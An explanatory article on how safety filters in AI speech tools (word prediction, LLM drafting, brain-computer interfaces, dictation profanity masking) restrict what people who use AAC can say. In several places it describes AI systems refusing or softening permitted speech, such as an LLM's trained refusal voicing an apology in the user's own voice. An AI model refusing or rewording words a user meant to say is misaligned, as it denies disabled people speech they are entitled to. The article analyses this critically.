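# Safety filters on AI systems that speak for disabled people

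## How machines speak for people, and where filters act

Augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) is any method that supports or replaces speech, from a board of printed letters to a computer that produces speech. People use it when their natural speech cannot meet all their daily needs, according to the National Academies' *The Promise of Assistive Technology to Enhance Activity and Work Participation* (2017). *Predictive Authoring for Brazilian Portuguese Augmentative and Alternative Communication* (2023) cites a 2013 estimate that perhaps 97 million people worldwide could benefit from AAC.

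Many AAC systems now use artificial intelligence to guess the user's next word, turn unclear speech into text, draft whole sentences or read text aloud in a copy of the user's old voice. Companies that supply these services often add safety filters, which are rules, word lists, classifiers or trained refusals that block, mask or change content the company considers harmful or offensive. The filters' designers mostly had in mind someone asking a chatbot for something. When a filter blocks a sentence that a disabled user meant for someone else in the room, the user may have no other way to say it.

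### Who uses AAC, and how fast

Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), the most common form of motor neuron disease, destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles. It can take away speech while leaving most people's command of language largely intact. Cerebral palsy, which results from damage to the developing brain, can make the muscles of speech hard to control from childhood. People who have their larynx removed because of cancer lose their natural voice. Aphasia, caused by a stroke or other brain injury, damages language itself, so people struggle to find or understand words even if their speech muscles work normally. Some autistic people speak little or not at all.

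*Toward Neuroadaptive Communication Interfaces* (2026) warns against treating motor, language and developmental conditions as interchangeable, and the warning applies to filters too. A person with ALS who meets a blocked word can usually spell out a different wording, though slowly. A person with aphasia may have needed a minute to find that word and may not find another. A child who speaks by pressing picture symbols has only the symbols on the board. *Foundation Models in Augmentative and Alternative Communication* (Di Paola, Muraro and colleagues, 2024) describes therapists, teachers and carers as choosing those symbols.

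Users enter words in several ways. Those with good hand control type on a keyboard or touchscreen. Others look at an on-screen key until an eye-tracking camera registers the choice. People with very little movement may use a switch, which they operate by pressing a button, blinking or puffing air. The software highlights one group of letters after another, and the user operates the switch when the right group lights up. A few people, all in research trials, have implants that read signals from the brain.

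All of these are slow. *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2025) puts ordinary speech at 125 to 185 words a minute and typical AAC at 12 to 18. Weinberg has typed to speak for more than a decade. Some users are far slower, and *It's Complicated* (Frisch, Wade and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of 2 words a minute. The best breakdown by method is in Koester and Arthanat's *Text Entry Rate Of Access Interfaces Used By People With Physical Impairments*, which pooled 39 studies and excluded able-bodied subjects. The first row below is the range for ordinary speech, and the other four are Koester and Arthanat's averages.

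| Method | Words a minute | Time for a ten-word sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary speech | 125–185 | 3 to 5 seconds |
| Speech recognition | 15.4 | 39 seconds |
| Physical keyboard | 12.5 | 48 seconds |
| On-screen keyboard with a cursor | 4.2 | about 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| On-screen keyboard with switch scanning | 1.7 | about 6 minutes |

Individual speeds ranged widely around these averages, from 48 words a minute for the fastest keyboard user to about half a word a minute for the slowest switch user. The average for switch users comes from only 34 people.

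At these speeds, every extra selection matters. In Nomon, a one-switch system that Frisch and colleagues discuss, users may have to activate the switch several times before the software can tell which letter they meant. The same paper lists fatigue and eye strain among the drawbacks, and notes that correcting errors can take up most of a user's time. *One Does Not Simply 'Mm-hmm'* (2025) reports that when the device lags, conversation partners see the AAC user as less capable or as disengaged. *Why So Serious?* (2024) points out that in a fast exchange, the user may miss the chance to speak.

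Word prediction, which offers likely next letters, words or phrases, is the standard remedy, but it does not always help. In one of the switch studies that Koester and Arthanat pooled, prediction made no difference with the original settings, but raised the rate from 1.5 to 2.7 words a minute after a change to the set-up. Reading the suggestions also takes time, which is wasted if the wanted word is not listed.

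### One message from intention to sound

Suppose a woman with motor neuron disease, who types with her eyes, wants to tell her carer: "This bloody hoist is hurting me again."

The sentence begins as an intention, before any software is involved. She then selects letters by resting her gaze on one after another. After three or four letters, the prediction software offers "hoist". Whether it ever offers "bloody" depends on the vocabulary its makers gave it. (If she still had some speech, a recogniser might turn her voice into text instead.) She may also be able to use drafting. She enters "hoist hurting", and a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained to continue text, proposes a full sentence for her to accept, change or reject. When the text is ready, she selects "speak" and a synthetic voice reads it out. This may be a voice clone, built from recordings of her made before she lost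 her speech to the disease. The carer hears the result but cannot tell what the software offered, dropped or reworded.

That chain mixes two jobs, voicing and drafting. In voicing, the system speaks, types or transmits words that the user has already chosen. When the woman has typed all seven words and presses "speak", the only correct output is those seven words. In drafting, the system proposes the wording. Weinberg and colleagues built a drafting tool from seven months of Weinberg's own messages. Their instructions to the model included "Your goal is to continue the user's message exactly as they would." Weinberg typed the opening of a message, and the model suggested an ending.

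The user of a drafting tool can reject a poor draft, but the same paper notes that rejecting or editing a suggestion often takes far more effort than accepting it, and the slower the user, the stronger the temptation to accept what is on the screen. If the model turns "this bloody hoist is hurting me" into "the hoist is a little uncomfortable", a woman who writes two words a minute has to decide whether correcting it is worth another three or four minutes. People disagree about who counts as the author of text accepted this way.

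### Casey Harrell's two million words

The fullest record of how much of a person's talk can go through such a chain concerns Casey Harrell, who worked in climate advocacy and learned at 41 that he had ALS. By 2023 he could communicate through an expert interpreter at 6.8 words a minute or with a head-controlled mouse at 6.3. That summer a surgeon placed four small arrays, 256 electrodes in all, in the part of his motor cortex that controls speech. The electrodes record brain activity, which a brain–computer interface (BCI) turns into text and computer commands.

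*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, June 2026) reports that Harrell used the system for 3,801 hours over nearly two years. He produced 183,060 sentences, or 1,960,163 words, at an average of 56 words a minute. He talked with family and friends, sent email, joined video calls and kept a full-time job, though he now consults part time. UC Davis Health's announcement, *Brain-computer interface enables independent, accurate communication for man living with ALS* (2026), gives matching figures.

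Both accounts stress that he did this without researchers present, which is true of all but roughly 300 of the 3,801 hours, going by the paper's own daily averages. Those hours fall in the first 281 days after surgery, when a research assistant had to set up the equipment and oversee its use. A family member or carer still spends about 20 minutes a day connecting him. He is one man in one trial, with wires running through his skull to a cart of computers, so the figures show what is possible but little about what most AAC users have.

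His system follows the same steps as the one above, but starts with attempted speech instead of a keyboard. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates which speech sound he is trying to make. A language model turns the sequence of sounds into likely words from a vocabulary of 125,000, and an LLM then re-ranks the candidate sentences. The words appear on a screen. He can correct them, rate their accuracy, and then have them typed into his computer or spoken in a voice modelled on the one he had before ALS. In Harrell and Card's *Living life through a brain-computer interface*, he calls this "brain-to-text-to-voice" and says he would like to get rid of the middle step, text. Most of the filters discussed below work on text, so they would act at that step.

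The decoder gets over 99% of words right on prompted sentences, but everyday talk is harder. Of his everyday sentences, 53% came out exactly right at once, he corrected another 13%, he rated 26% "mostly correct", and the remaining 8% or so were wrong. Correcting a sentence is slow even for him. *A Personalized and Adaptable User Interface* (Peracha, Iacobacci and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing individual words took 46 seconds on average, in sentences averaging 18 words. At his usual pace he could have said such a sentence twice in that time. He still makes corrections, and when asked about his errors in the supplement to *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (2026), he put many of them down to "my obsession about trying to get the exact right word".

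Harrell's case also shows that producing a single sentence can involve both drafting and voicing. Until he accepts the text, the language models propose words, though only as guesses at what he has already tried to say. Once he presses play, the words are fixed and the system only voices them.

### Four kinds of filter

The simplest filter compares each word with a list and masks or deletes the matches. Harrell's system has a profanity filter of this kind, which the researchers added on day 484 and which he can switch on or off from his own menu. Anyone who can read the list can predict what the filter will do. But the filter doesn't account for meaning, so if the list contains "bloody", it will catch the word both when a user swears about a "bloody hoist" and when they describe a "bloody bandage".

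A classifier is a statistical model that gives a message a score, such as an estimated 0.8 probability that it is a threat. The filter blocks any message that scores above a chosen threshold. A harmless message that the filter treats as harmful is a false positive, and a harmful message that it lets through is a false negative. For a given classifier, raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives, and lowering it does the opposite.

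The same trade-off applies to the detector in Harrell's equipment that decides whether he is trying to click a mouse. It makes a new estimate every 10 milliseconds, and the computer registers a click only if "click" ranks first in at least a set share of the estimates within a 70-millisecond window. Raising that share reduces accidental clicks but makes the computer ignore more real ones. Harrell can adjust the setting himself on screen whenever he wants, but someone whose sentences pass through a content classifier on a company's server usually has no such control.

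Small error rates add up when a person speaks entirely through a machine. Harrell produced about 412 sentences on each day he used the system. If a classifier had screened them and wrongly stopped 1% of the harmless ones, he would have lost about four sentences a day, or some 1,830 over the whole period. If one sentence in 10,000 was truly harmful and the classifier caught nine in ten of those, it would have stopped about 16 harmful sentences, and more than 99% of everything it blocked would have been harmless. These rates are invented for illustration, but the same pattern holds wherever harmful messages are rare, as they surely are in talk about dinner, work and pain.

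The third kind of filter is part of the language model itself. Developers train an LLM to decline certain requests, so there is no list to read or threshold to adjust. The user may get an outright refusal or a blander version of what they wanted. If an AAC app sends the model's reply straight to the speech engine, the listener could hear the model's apology in the user's own voice. For BCIs, *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026) recommends that decoders be able to abstain when it is unclear what the user is saying. Unlike a trained refusal, which can withhold words the user meant, this kind of abstention protects users from having unintended words spoken for them.

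The last kind, account enforcement, cuts off a user's access to the whole service when the provider finds enough violations, or one it thinks serious. A voice-cloning company did this to Joyce Esser, who has motor neuron disease. False positives count as violations, so at four wrong flags a day, a rule that closed accounts after ten flags would shut out a user like Harrell on the third day.

Where the software runs determines which of these can affect a user. Harrell's language models run entirely on computers in his home, so no outside company can refuse a sentence or close an account. Weinberg's drafting model ran on a cloud service, so both were possible. A privacy setting does not change this. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) explains that starting the decoder, releasing a message and storing data are separate design decisions, so switching off storage does not affect which messages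 the system will release.

### What a chatbot's filter takes for granted

In a conversation with a chatbot, the user asks and the machine answers. The company can reasonably treat the answer as its own product and decline to supply some answers. A user who is refused loses the machine's help but can still speak. For example, someone whose chatbot will not write an insult can still say it to a friend.

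A speech device is meant to speak the user's words, unchanged, to a listener. The woman with the hoist is only asking the machine to say her text aloud, but a filter built for chat will treat it as a request, or as evidence of what she wants from the machine. "I could kill him" looks like a disclosure when someone types it to a chatbot, but it is ordinary speech when said across a kitchen table about a brother who has eaten the last of the cake. The server receives the sentence without any of that context.

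The designers have an excuse, since the server receives little information about who is using the voice and why. A company that sells synthetic voices may get the same kind of text, in the same format, from an audiobook publisher, a disabled customer and a fraudster imitating somebody's daughter. Unless something marks the disabled customer's account or app as a person's means of speech, the company can judge the request only by its words. The chatbot model also fits drafting better than voicing, because a drafting tool does compose something new when a user prompts it.

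## Words left out of vocabularies and word prediction

Long before chatbot filters were added to speech devices, AAC users found that their devices lacked words they wanted to say. A user who speaks by choosing pictures has to wait until someone else adds the missing word.

### Who chooses the words

A symbol vocabulary usually begins as a commercial product made up of linked pages of buttons. Each button has a word and a picture, and pressing it speaks the word or adds it to a sentence. Therapists, families and school staff then add the names of relatives and pets, hide what they think the user is not ready for, and sometimes delete words.

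AAC WEST's *Editing vocabulary*, guidance from a specialist National Health Service team in England, advises families to agree on one main editor, ask the user for suggestions and review the words at least once a school term. It advises against deleting words, and against moving buttons because users learn where a word is as a movement of the hand or eye. It also advises families to keep the device's access code from young users and from anyone else who may not understand the editing rules. These are sensible ways to keep a vocabulary in order, since a dozen well-meaning editors could make it unusable. They also mean that a young user can ask for a word but cannot add it. Light, Fager and colleagues (2025), in *Dismantling societal barriers that limit people who need or use AAC*, write that the people around AAC users hold "substantial power" over their access to communication tools.

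Some words are missing because the symbol sets can't represent them. *Reducing the Risk of Being a Victim of Crime in South Africa* (Bornman, Bryen and colleagues, 2011) describes an earlier study in which Bryen drew up word lists for adult life with help from AAC users and professionals, then checked them against the three major symbol sets in the United States. The sets could represent only 39% to 78% of the words about sex and 39% to 81% of the words about crime and abuse.

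Bornman and Bryen's team then asked 36 people in South Africa, mostly teachers and therapists, which words someone would need to report a crime, abuse or neglect. Working in four language groups, the participants listed 220 words, 56 of which appeared on at least two groups' lists. The country's most widely used symbol set had 219 pictures for those 56 words but none for "swear" or "threaten", so people who relied on it had no picture for reporting that someone had sworn at them or threatened them. The researchers had to create pictures for those two words.

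### Swearing, slang and sex

Hali Strickler, a speech-language pathologist at Temple University in Philadelphia, has done much of the research on the words these products leave out. In *Uncensored AAC*, Strickler (2022) reported that many teenagers and adults had no swear words or slang on their devices, and that words about sexuality were hard to find. Some vocabularies for Grid, an AAC app, came with a page of swear words, and Proloquo2Go, another app, had recently added explicit symbols to its library. In many other products, the words were not easy to reach, and somebody had to add them by hand.

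She compared this absence with research on ordinary speech to show how odd it is. Swear words make up about 0.5% of speech, half as much as "we", "us" and "our" together. At that rate, the two million words that Casey Harrell produced through his brain implant would include nearly 10,000 swear words. Children start swearing at around two, know 30 to 40 "bad" words by the time they start school, and swear much like adults by 11 or 12, so a 15-year-old whose device has no swear words sounds different from the rest of the class.

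Strickler quotes an interview study by Mary Wickenden in which a teenage user, asked about slang, replied, "THAT'S WHAT TEENAGERS USE AND I AM ONE." Others in that study complained that they needed a parent, therapist or teacher to add new words, and that adults filtered what they could say. In another study on Strickler's slides, the most important words for an adolescent user included "shut up", "piss off", "leave me alone" and "ha ha".

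Adults who grew up with AAC describe the same problem. At a conference in September 2026, the AAC user Jamie Preece and the therapist Becky Fry gave a session on "taboo" words. In their abstract, published in Communication Matters' *CM2026 International AAC Conference Book of Abstracts* (2026), they argue that people who lack these words may be unable to report abuse, express emotion or explore who they are. Preece adds, "Words are more than talking tools; they are thinking tools." On a slide accompanying *External challenges for individuals who need or use AAC* (Holyfield, Light and colleagues, 2025), a paper Preece co-wrote, a speaker says "I wanted to make a joke" and complains that everyone wanted to start with "wants and needs", which made the speaker boring.

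There is also a small physiological argument for including swear words. *Ethical Considerations in Augmentative and Alternative Communication*, a training course for therapists by Brazas and Speaker-Christensen, cites a 2009 experiment in which people kept their hands in icy water longer, and felt less pain, when they repeated a swear word than when they repeated a neutral one. This suggests that saying "bloody" when complaining about a painful hoist might ease the pain, although the volunteers used their own voices and the result may not carry over to a synthetic one.

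The reasons Strickler lists for words being left out include helpers' own distaste, the belief that the user would not understand, and a habit of substituting something more "appropriate". They also include parents not knowing the current slang and nobody updating the device as a child grows up. These last two leave a teenager just as short of words, even though nobody has decided to censor anything.

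The products have improved. *Communication, Connection, & Consent* (Strickler, 2025) shows that by January 2025 several companies offered ready-made pages on sexuality, puberty, reproduction and violence. The makers now also argue for including such words. In Smartbox's recorded talk *Uncensored AAC from Research to Reality* (2026), Strickler and the firm's head of content make the case for including swearing, slang and sexual vocabulary. Tobii Dynavox, a large maker of speech devices, runs Gaddy's course *Talking About the Taboo*, which covers why such words belong on a device and how to discuss them with families who object.

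Yet a survey from April 2026, *AAC Communication Partners' Knowledge of Abuse-Related Vocabulary Organization on AAC Devices*, found little abuse vocabulary on users' devices, especially for sexual, financial and cultural abuse. Many respondents were uneasy about teaching it. Products can include these words without showing them on the pages a user sees. Some respondents may also have missed words that were there, since most systems had no single folder for them. The abstract gives no sample size, so we can't tell from it how common any of this is.

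Most of the evidence comes from therapists, advocates and companies that favour a fuller vocabulary. A team at Flinders University in Australia took a more neutral approach, asking speech pathologists and adults who use AAC, in separate surveys, whether devices should allow swearing, flirting and expressions of anger. Cerebral Palsy Alliance advertised the surveys in *Exploring Taboo Language in AAC Systems*. They closed on 12 August 2026, and no results have appeared yet.

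### Reporting abuse

The missing words matter most to someone who has to report abuse. *Reduce vulnerability for nonspeaking people*, from AssistiveWare, the company behind Proloquo2Go, points out that many users have only the words others gave them, and that they need names for private body parts. *Sex Education for AAC Users* (2025), a webinar from Oregon Health & Science University, passes on a recommendation that schools directly teach young users the words for saying no and reporting abuse.

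Training material on the subject relies on two sets of figures that deserve a closer look, both of which appear in Strickler's 2022 and 2025 slides. In the first, 45% of 40 adult AAC users had experienced crime or abuse, and 28% reported it to the police. In the second, 73% to 88% of participants in the Speak Up Project had "no means" to communicate about healthy sexuality and related topics.

The 45% comes from a survey that Diane Bryen, Allison Carey and Beverly Frantz published in 2003. Chandler, Van der Loos and colleagues (2022), in *Brain Computer Interfaces and Communication Disabilities*, confirm the percentage and the sample of 40. They add that most respondents also had physical disabilities, which raise the risk of abuse and could explain the high rate. The most common offences were theft, physical threats and attacks, and unwanted sexual touching.

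Forty-five per cent of 40 people is 18. Strickler doesn't say in the slides what the 28% is a share of, but lists it directly under the 45%, and five out of 18 is 28%. If the 28% is a share of those 18 people, the claim that about a quarter of abused AAC users go to the police is based on five people. Even if the 18 were a random sample of victims, the true share could be anywhere from about an eighth to a half.

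RERC on AAC (2025), a summary by an American research centre, also reports from the same survey that 71% of the victims had been victimised repeatedly and 97% knew the perpetrators. The 97% figure cannot be a share of 18 people, because 17 out of 18 is 94% and 18 out of 18 is 100%. It is presumably a share of incidents or offenders.

The survey also does not show that the others kept quiet because they lacked a word. Bryen and Wickman (2011), in *Ending the Silence of People with Little or No Functional Speech*, list several other reasons, none of which a complete vocabulary would remove. Victims fear reprisals, especially when the abuser is also their carer. Communities and care providers cover up crimes. Police and lawyers often don't know how to help a disabled person, and listeners are less likely to believe someone they find hard to understand.

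The Speak Up figure is harder to verify. It comes from *Reducing the risk of sexual abuse* (Collier, McGhie-Richmond and colleagues, 2006), which describes a three-year project. The abstract supports the general finding that most participants had "no way of communicating about sexuality and abuse", but it gives neither the percentages nor the number of people they are based on. The range from 73% to 88% probably covers several topics, as Strickler's wording suggests. People who join a project about sexual abuse may also differ from AAC users in general, and the work is 20 years old.

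The data are old and limited, and nobody seems to have measured whether adding the words leads more people to report. But it is clear how missing words make reporting harder. Someone who can't spell and whose device has no word for rape has to convey it with "hurt", "man" and "bed" and hope that the listener guesses right. Pictures can replace some words. Bornman and colleagues left the names of body parts off their list because the back of the board would have a drawing of a body for the user to point to.

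It also matters when words are added to a device. Chandler and colleagues describe the trial of a man for sexually assaulting a woman with cerebral palsy and intellectual disabilities, who testified with a speech device. Before the trial, a rehabilitation worker had asked her yes-or-no questions to find out what she wanted to say, so that the phrases could be added to the device. The defence called the phrases hearsay, and the trial court excluded them, though it allowed her answers to yes-or-no questions. The man lost his appeal, and the appeal court held that her use of the device was not hearsay when she was present and could answer with whatever words she wished. Even so, words that a helper installs after an allegation, unlike words already on the device, invite the suspicion that the helper chose them.

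The charge in that case was typical of those that reach court. Bryen and Wickman found 14 American cases from 1972 to 2006 in which an alleged victim had little or no speech, and 12 of them involved sexual assault or rape. Theft and threats seem to reach court rarely, so the cases are a poor guide to crime in general, but they show what vocabulary a witness is likely to need.

### Hiding a word or deleting it

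Some of the reasons people hide words are good. *Every Word Matters*, which the device maker AbleNet wrote for parents, accepts that families may be startled to find pages on alcohol, body parts and sexuality on a small child's device. Brazas and Speaker-Christensen say a therapist should consider religion, family custom, the child's age and the school district.

Schools also have practical reasons to hide buttons. The same course quotes a team that had hidden them to speed up access at school, to reduce accidental presses, and to remove words the pupil "likes to perseverate on" (repeat over and over). Faster access and fewer accidental presses are real benefits. For a pupil who uses switch scanning, every extra button can lengthen the wait for the right one. The benefit of removing words the pupil repeats is more doubtful. Brazas and Speaker-Christensen warn staff against counting a press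 as accidental just because the therapist was hoping for a different word.

The makers usually reply that a word can be hidden without being deleted. AbleNet suggests that parents keep every word, hide any that seem too mature for the child, and plan when to bring them back. Hiding a word is better than deleting it because the button keeps its place, so the user will not have to relearn the layout, and the word can be restored quickly.

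Users, though, can no more use a hidden word than a deleted one. A parent can tell a speaking child off for swearing but can't take away the child's ability to say the word. The person who can unhide a word may also be the person the user needs to report, since the groups identified as perpetrators in the 2003 survey are largely the ones who edit vocabularies. According to Chandler and colleagues, the perpetrators were most often professional staff such as personal assistants, teachers and medical workers, followed by friends and acquaintances, and then family.

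The compromise therefore works much better for "piss off" than for "penis". A seven-year-old loses little by waiting for "piss off", but a user may need "penis" at any age, and nobody can predict when. Strickler draws the line in roughly the same place. She suggests proper names for body parts and the words "stop", "no" and "touch" even for the youngest children, but leaves words for intimacy until high school, when they depend on the user's own preference. The arguments about age don't apply to an adult who wants a swear word, and the remaining objection is mostly other people's discomfort.

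### How prediction loses a word

Users who can spell are able to say anything in the end. For them, a filter on word prediction changes how long it takes.

The woman from earlier who wants to complain about "this bloody hoist" has typed "This b". The software uses those letters to estimate a probability for each word that could come next, ranks the words, and shows her the top few. These might be "big", "bloody" and "bed". If the makers have added a block list, the software removes "bloody" after the ranking and moves the next word up, so she sees "big", "bed" and "box". She gets no sign that a word is missing, and she has to spell out "bloody" to use it.

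A word can also be lost much earlier, when developers choose the model's training text. If they remove swearing, using a word list or a toxicity classifier that scores how offensive a passage seems, the model gives "bloody" a low probability, so the word never reaches the top of the ranking. As with a trained refusal, there is then no list of blocked words to inspect.

*Adapting Large Language Models for Character-based Augmentative and Alternative Communication* (Gaines and Vertanen, 2025) uses substitutes for real messages from AAC users, which are hard to obtain for practical, ethical and privacy reasons. Gaines and Vertanen trained a classifier on forum posts, text messages and everyday dialogues, then used it to pick similar sentences from two much larger collections, film subtitles and a web corpus called C4. Any kind of talk that was rare in the examples would tend to be rare in the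 selection too. Colin Raffel and colleagues, who built C4, had also removed every web page that contained any word on a public list of obscenities. Film subtitles presumably contain more of these words than C4 does.

Many people know this sort of filtering from phone keyboards. In 2013 Michael Keller reported in the *Daily Beast* that iPhones would not correct slight misspellings of words such as "abortion", "rape" and "murder", although people could still type them in full. Apple's autocorrect was better known for changing a common swear word to "ducking". In June 2023 the company announced that its keyboard would learn the swear word from people who used it. Google's Gboard has offered a "Block offensive words" setting that users can turn on or off. For most people the filtering was a joke or a small annoyance, because they can type four more letters in about a second.

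### What a missing suggestion costs

At 2 words a minute it takes much longer. Counting a word as five characters including the space, that speed is 10 characters a minute, or 6 seconds for each selection. "Arse" and a space take five selections, or 30 seconds. If the software offers the word after its first letter and adds the space itself, the user needs two selections, or 12 seconds. Blocking the suggestion costs 18 seconds, and longer words cost more:

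| Word | Spelled in full | Offered after one letter | Extra time if blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| arse | 30 seconds | 12 seconds | 18 seconds |
| penis | 36 seconds | 12 seconds | 24 seconds |
| bloody | 42 seconds | 12 seconds | 30 seconds |
| assaulted | 60 seconds | 12 seconds | 48 seconds |

These figures are illustrative. They leave out mistakes and the time spent reading suggestions, and real software might need two or three letters before offering the word. Autocorrect can delay the user more than a block list does. If it turns "arse" into "are", the user has to delete the space and the "e", then type "s", "e" and a space again. This takes another 30 seconds, and the software may make the same change again.

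Information theory gives a more general measure that also covers words a model ranks low but doesn't block. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the software gives a word probability *p*, even an ideal interface needs −log₂(*p*) bits from the user to select it. A word with probability 1/32 needs 5 bits, since 2⁵ = 32, and a word with probability 1/1024 needs 10. So if cleaner training data cuts a word's probability from 1/32 to 1/1024 (these figures are also illustrative), the user has to supply 5 more bits. Someone using a single switch would have to make at least five more yes-or-no choices, and real systems are less efficient than the ideal.

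Gaines and Vertanen's results show how much prediction helps with ordinary text. With 28 possible characters (the letters, an apostrophe and a space) and no prediction, each character takes 4.8 bits. The 331-million-parameter model they chose to develop further reduced this to about 1.2 bits on average, even before they adapted it to AAC. At those rates, a five-character word takes about 6 bits instead of 24. The user loses much of that saving when a model predicts a word poorly.

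A poor prediction can be worse than none. Language models read text in chunks that may be longer than one letter, which can make their predictions less accurate when a word is half typed. Gaines and Vertanen tested a model on the letter that follows "yeste". The simplest way of reading off the probability of "r" gave 0.0047, or 7.7 bits, well above the 4.8 bits needed with no model. When they let the model divide the unfinished word into chunks again, the probability rose to 0.9999 and the number of bits fell almost to zero. Censorship did not cause the low probability for "yesterday", but a model trained on cleaned text could similarly give a swear word too low a probability.

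Dasher is an interface in which the user steers a cursor through boxes of letters, with larger boxes for more likely letters. As a letter's probability approaches zero, the effort needed to select it grows without limit. A letter with zero probability would have no box, so the user could never select it. Similarly, a person who speaks with picture symbols can't select a word that has no button.

Software can cap the penalty by letting users limit the model's influence. Suppose a setting takes 10% of the probability and spreads it evenly over the 28 characters. Every character then has a probability of at least 1 in 280, so none can require more than about 8.1 bits. The setting adds up to 0.15 bits to each of the other characters, which is about an eighth more work on ordinary text at Gaines and Vertanen's average. Users should have control over the setting because someone who swears often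 or mixes languages might gladly accept the extra work, while someone with more conventional habits might not. This control would be easier to provide if the model ran on the user's own device, and Gaines and Vertanen chose their model partly because it was small enough that it could plausibly do so.

Dasher's original prediction method also helps by adapting continually to what its user writes, so a word that starts out unlikely becomes easier to write each time she uses it. A block list applied after the ranking cancels this benefit, because the software will not offer a blocked word such as "bloody" however often she types it.

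## Dictation that masks or mishears words

Many people who cannot use a keyboard can still speak, and dictation is often their best way to write. It was the fastest method in Koester and Arthanat's figures. Other people, whose speech strangers struggle to follow, use a speech recogniser to turn it into text for someone to read or for a synthetic voice to say. In both cases, the software can lose a word by recognising it wrongly or by masking it after recognising it correctly.

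A recogniser first estimates which sounds the audio contains. It then multiplies how well each candidate word fits those sounds by the probability a language model gives that word after the preceding words, and writes the word with the highest product. Suppose someone says "you're a bully", and the language model gives "bully" a probability of 0.01 and "bullet" 0.0005. If the speech is clear, the fit might be 0.5 for "bully" and 0.4 for "bullet", so "bully" has by far the higher product. If the end of the word is unclear, the fit might be 0.02 for "bully" and 0.5 for "bullet". The products are then 0.0002 for "bully" and 0.00025 for "bullet", so the recogniser writes "bullet".

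Those numbers are invented, but *What Counts as an Error?* (Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki, 2026) reports the same mistake in OpenAI's recogniser, Whisper, when it transcribed a person who stammers. Newer systems like Whisper do both kinds of scoring in a single neural network, which still has to weigh the sound against the likely wording.

Formatting comes last. In the speech service on Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to Microsoft's *Display text format*, this step turns "nine hundred dollars" into "$900", adds capitals and punctuation, deletes "uh" and repeated words, and applies a profanity filter with three settings. Suppose a woman dictates a complaint about her carer, and the filter's list includes the word "dick":

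| Setting | Text on the screen |
|---|---|
| Raw | The carer sent me dick pics last night. |
| Masked (the default) | The carer sent me **** pics last night. |
| Removed | The carer sent me pics last night. |

A reader of the masked version can at least tell that the filter hid something. The version with the word removed is a complete sentence about photographs, so readers would not suspect that a word is missing.

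The filter changes only the display text. The service also sends the app an unfiltered version, so a developer could show the user how the recogniser transcribed her speech. However, Microsoft reserves the right to withhold any word it considers inappropriate, whatever the setting.

### Who can switch the filter off

For years, the voice typing tool in Windows masked swear words, and users could not turn the filter off. In April 2025, Microsoft gave testers an off switch in response to what *Announcing Windows 11 Insider Preview Build 22635.5305 (Beta Channel)* (2025) calls "the top customer feedback for voice typing". Microsoft then began bringing the switch to other Windows 11 users through an optional update, described in *May 28, 2025—KB5058499 (OS Build 26100.4202) Preview* (2025). The filter stays on unless the user changes it, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Windows will now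 let you swear at it*. With the filter off, voice typing enters every word as the user says it, according to Geek Rewind's *How to filter profanity in Windows 11 voice typing*, which adds that some versions of Windows 11 may still lack the switch.

Voice access is a separate Windows tool for people who control their computer by speaking. According to Microsoft's *Dictate text with voice*, its filter is on by default and can be switched off in the tool's own menu. Microsoft later changed the default for live captions in Teams, its meeting software. From June 2026, it turned the captions filter off for everyone who had never set it, citing accuracy, accessibility and regulation, including in the EU (Microsoft, 2026). It is odd that voice access, which Microsoft lists among its accessibility features, masks words by default when captions do not.

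When another company builds an app on Azure, that company decides whether profanity is masked. Microsoft explains that the service masks profanity unless the app sends a different setting with each request. Speakers can change the setting only if the developer has provided a button for it.

Google's default is harder to establish because its help page for dictation on Android, *Type with your voice*, does not mention a filter. A Samsung tablet manual lists "Block offensive words" among the options for Google voice typing. How-To Geek's *How to disable the profanity filter in Google Assistant* explains how to turn the filter off, which suggests that it is on by default. Dictation in a web browser also masks profanity by default, according to Dictanote's *Remove Censorship/Profanity Filter*. Dictanote's makers sell an add-on that can undo the masking in seven languages.

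Apple's dictation appears to leave swear words alone unless someone restricts them in Screen Time, the iPhone's parental controls. iDownloadBlog's *How to filter mature language for Siri and Dictation* shows that dictation produces asterisks when the restriction is on. In a developer toolkit available since iOS 26, Apple's *SpeechTranscriber.Preset* also treats "etiquette filtering" as something to add. This default suits most adults, but a passcode can protect Screen Time. If a relative or carer set up the phone and kept the passcode, a disabled adult may be as unable to change the setting as a child whose parents hold the access code to a speech device.

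Other companies handle profanity differently. AssemblyAI leaves its filter off by default, and CareScribe lets users of its dictation tool turn the filter on or off with a checkbox (*How to Turn On or Off the Profanity Filter*). DeepL's transcription and translation product always masks profanity, and neither users nor their administrators can turn this off.

### Correcting a masked word by voice

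A person who can type can replace a masked word's asterisks in a second or two, but a person who dictates because they cannot type has to make the correction by voice, through the same recogniser. Repeating a misheard word more clearly may fix it, but repeating a masked word just produces more asterisks.

In voice access, the user can say "correct that" and pick from a list of alternatives. If the word is not there, "spell that" opens a window for dictating it letter by letter. Microsoft advises saying the letters in quick succession, which is hard for anyone with slow or slurred speech. Voice access also has an on-screen keyboard with a number on each key. To replace the asterisks with "dick", the user selects them, then says "show keyboard", four numbers and "hide keyboard". If the recogniser gets 95% of commands right, the six commands after the selection all succeed about 74% of the time.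 At 85%, that falls to about 38%.

The effect of masking or omitting a word depends on the message. A witness statement may need to record the exact words of a threat or an insult, and a quotation with a word missing may misrepresent the person quoted. A patient may know only the vulgar name for a body part, or be too frightened to think of the polite one, and a doctor who receives "my is bleeding" has to ask where. In a message to a partner, asterisks make the sender look embarrassed by something they meant to say. If a synthetic voice reads the message aloud, the partner might hear a gap or the word "asterisk".

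Published evidence that masking has harmed disabled people in these ways is thin. The complaints that are easy to find come from people who mention no disability. In *voice text censorship*, a thread on Google's support forum, someone who dictates while driving wanted a single button to stop the phone censoring. Of these complaints, this is the closest to a disabled user's position, because a driver cannot safely type a correction. Feldman, in *Why is Apple speech recognition so lousy and getting worse?*, posted on a forum for blind Apple users in 2022, complained about accuracy, not masking. Disabled people may well have contributed to the "top customer feedback" that Microsoft acted on, but its announcement does not identify who sent it.

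### How often recognisers get impaired speech wrong

Researchers have measured recognition errors much more carefully. They usually use word error rate, which is the number of words the recogniser replaced, dropped or added, divided by the number the person said.

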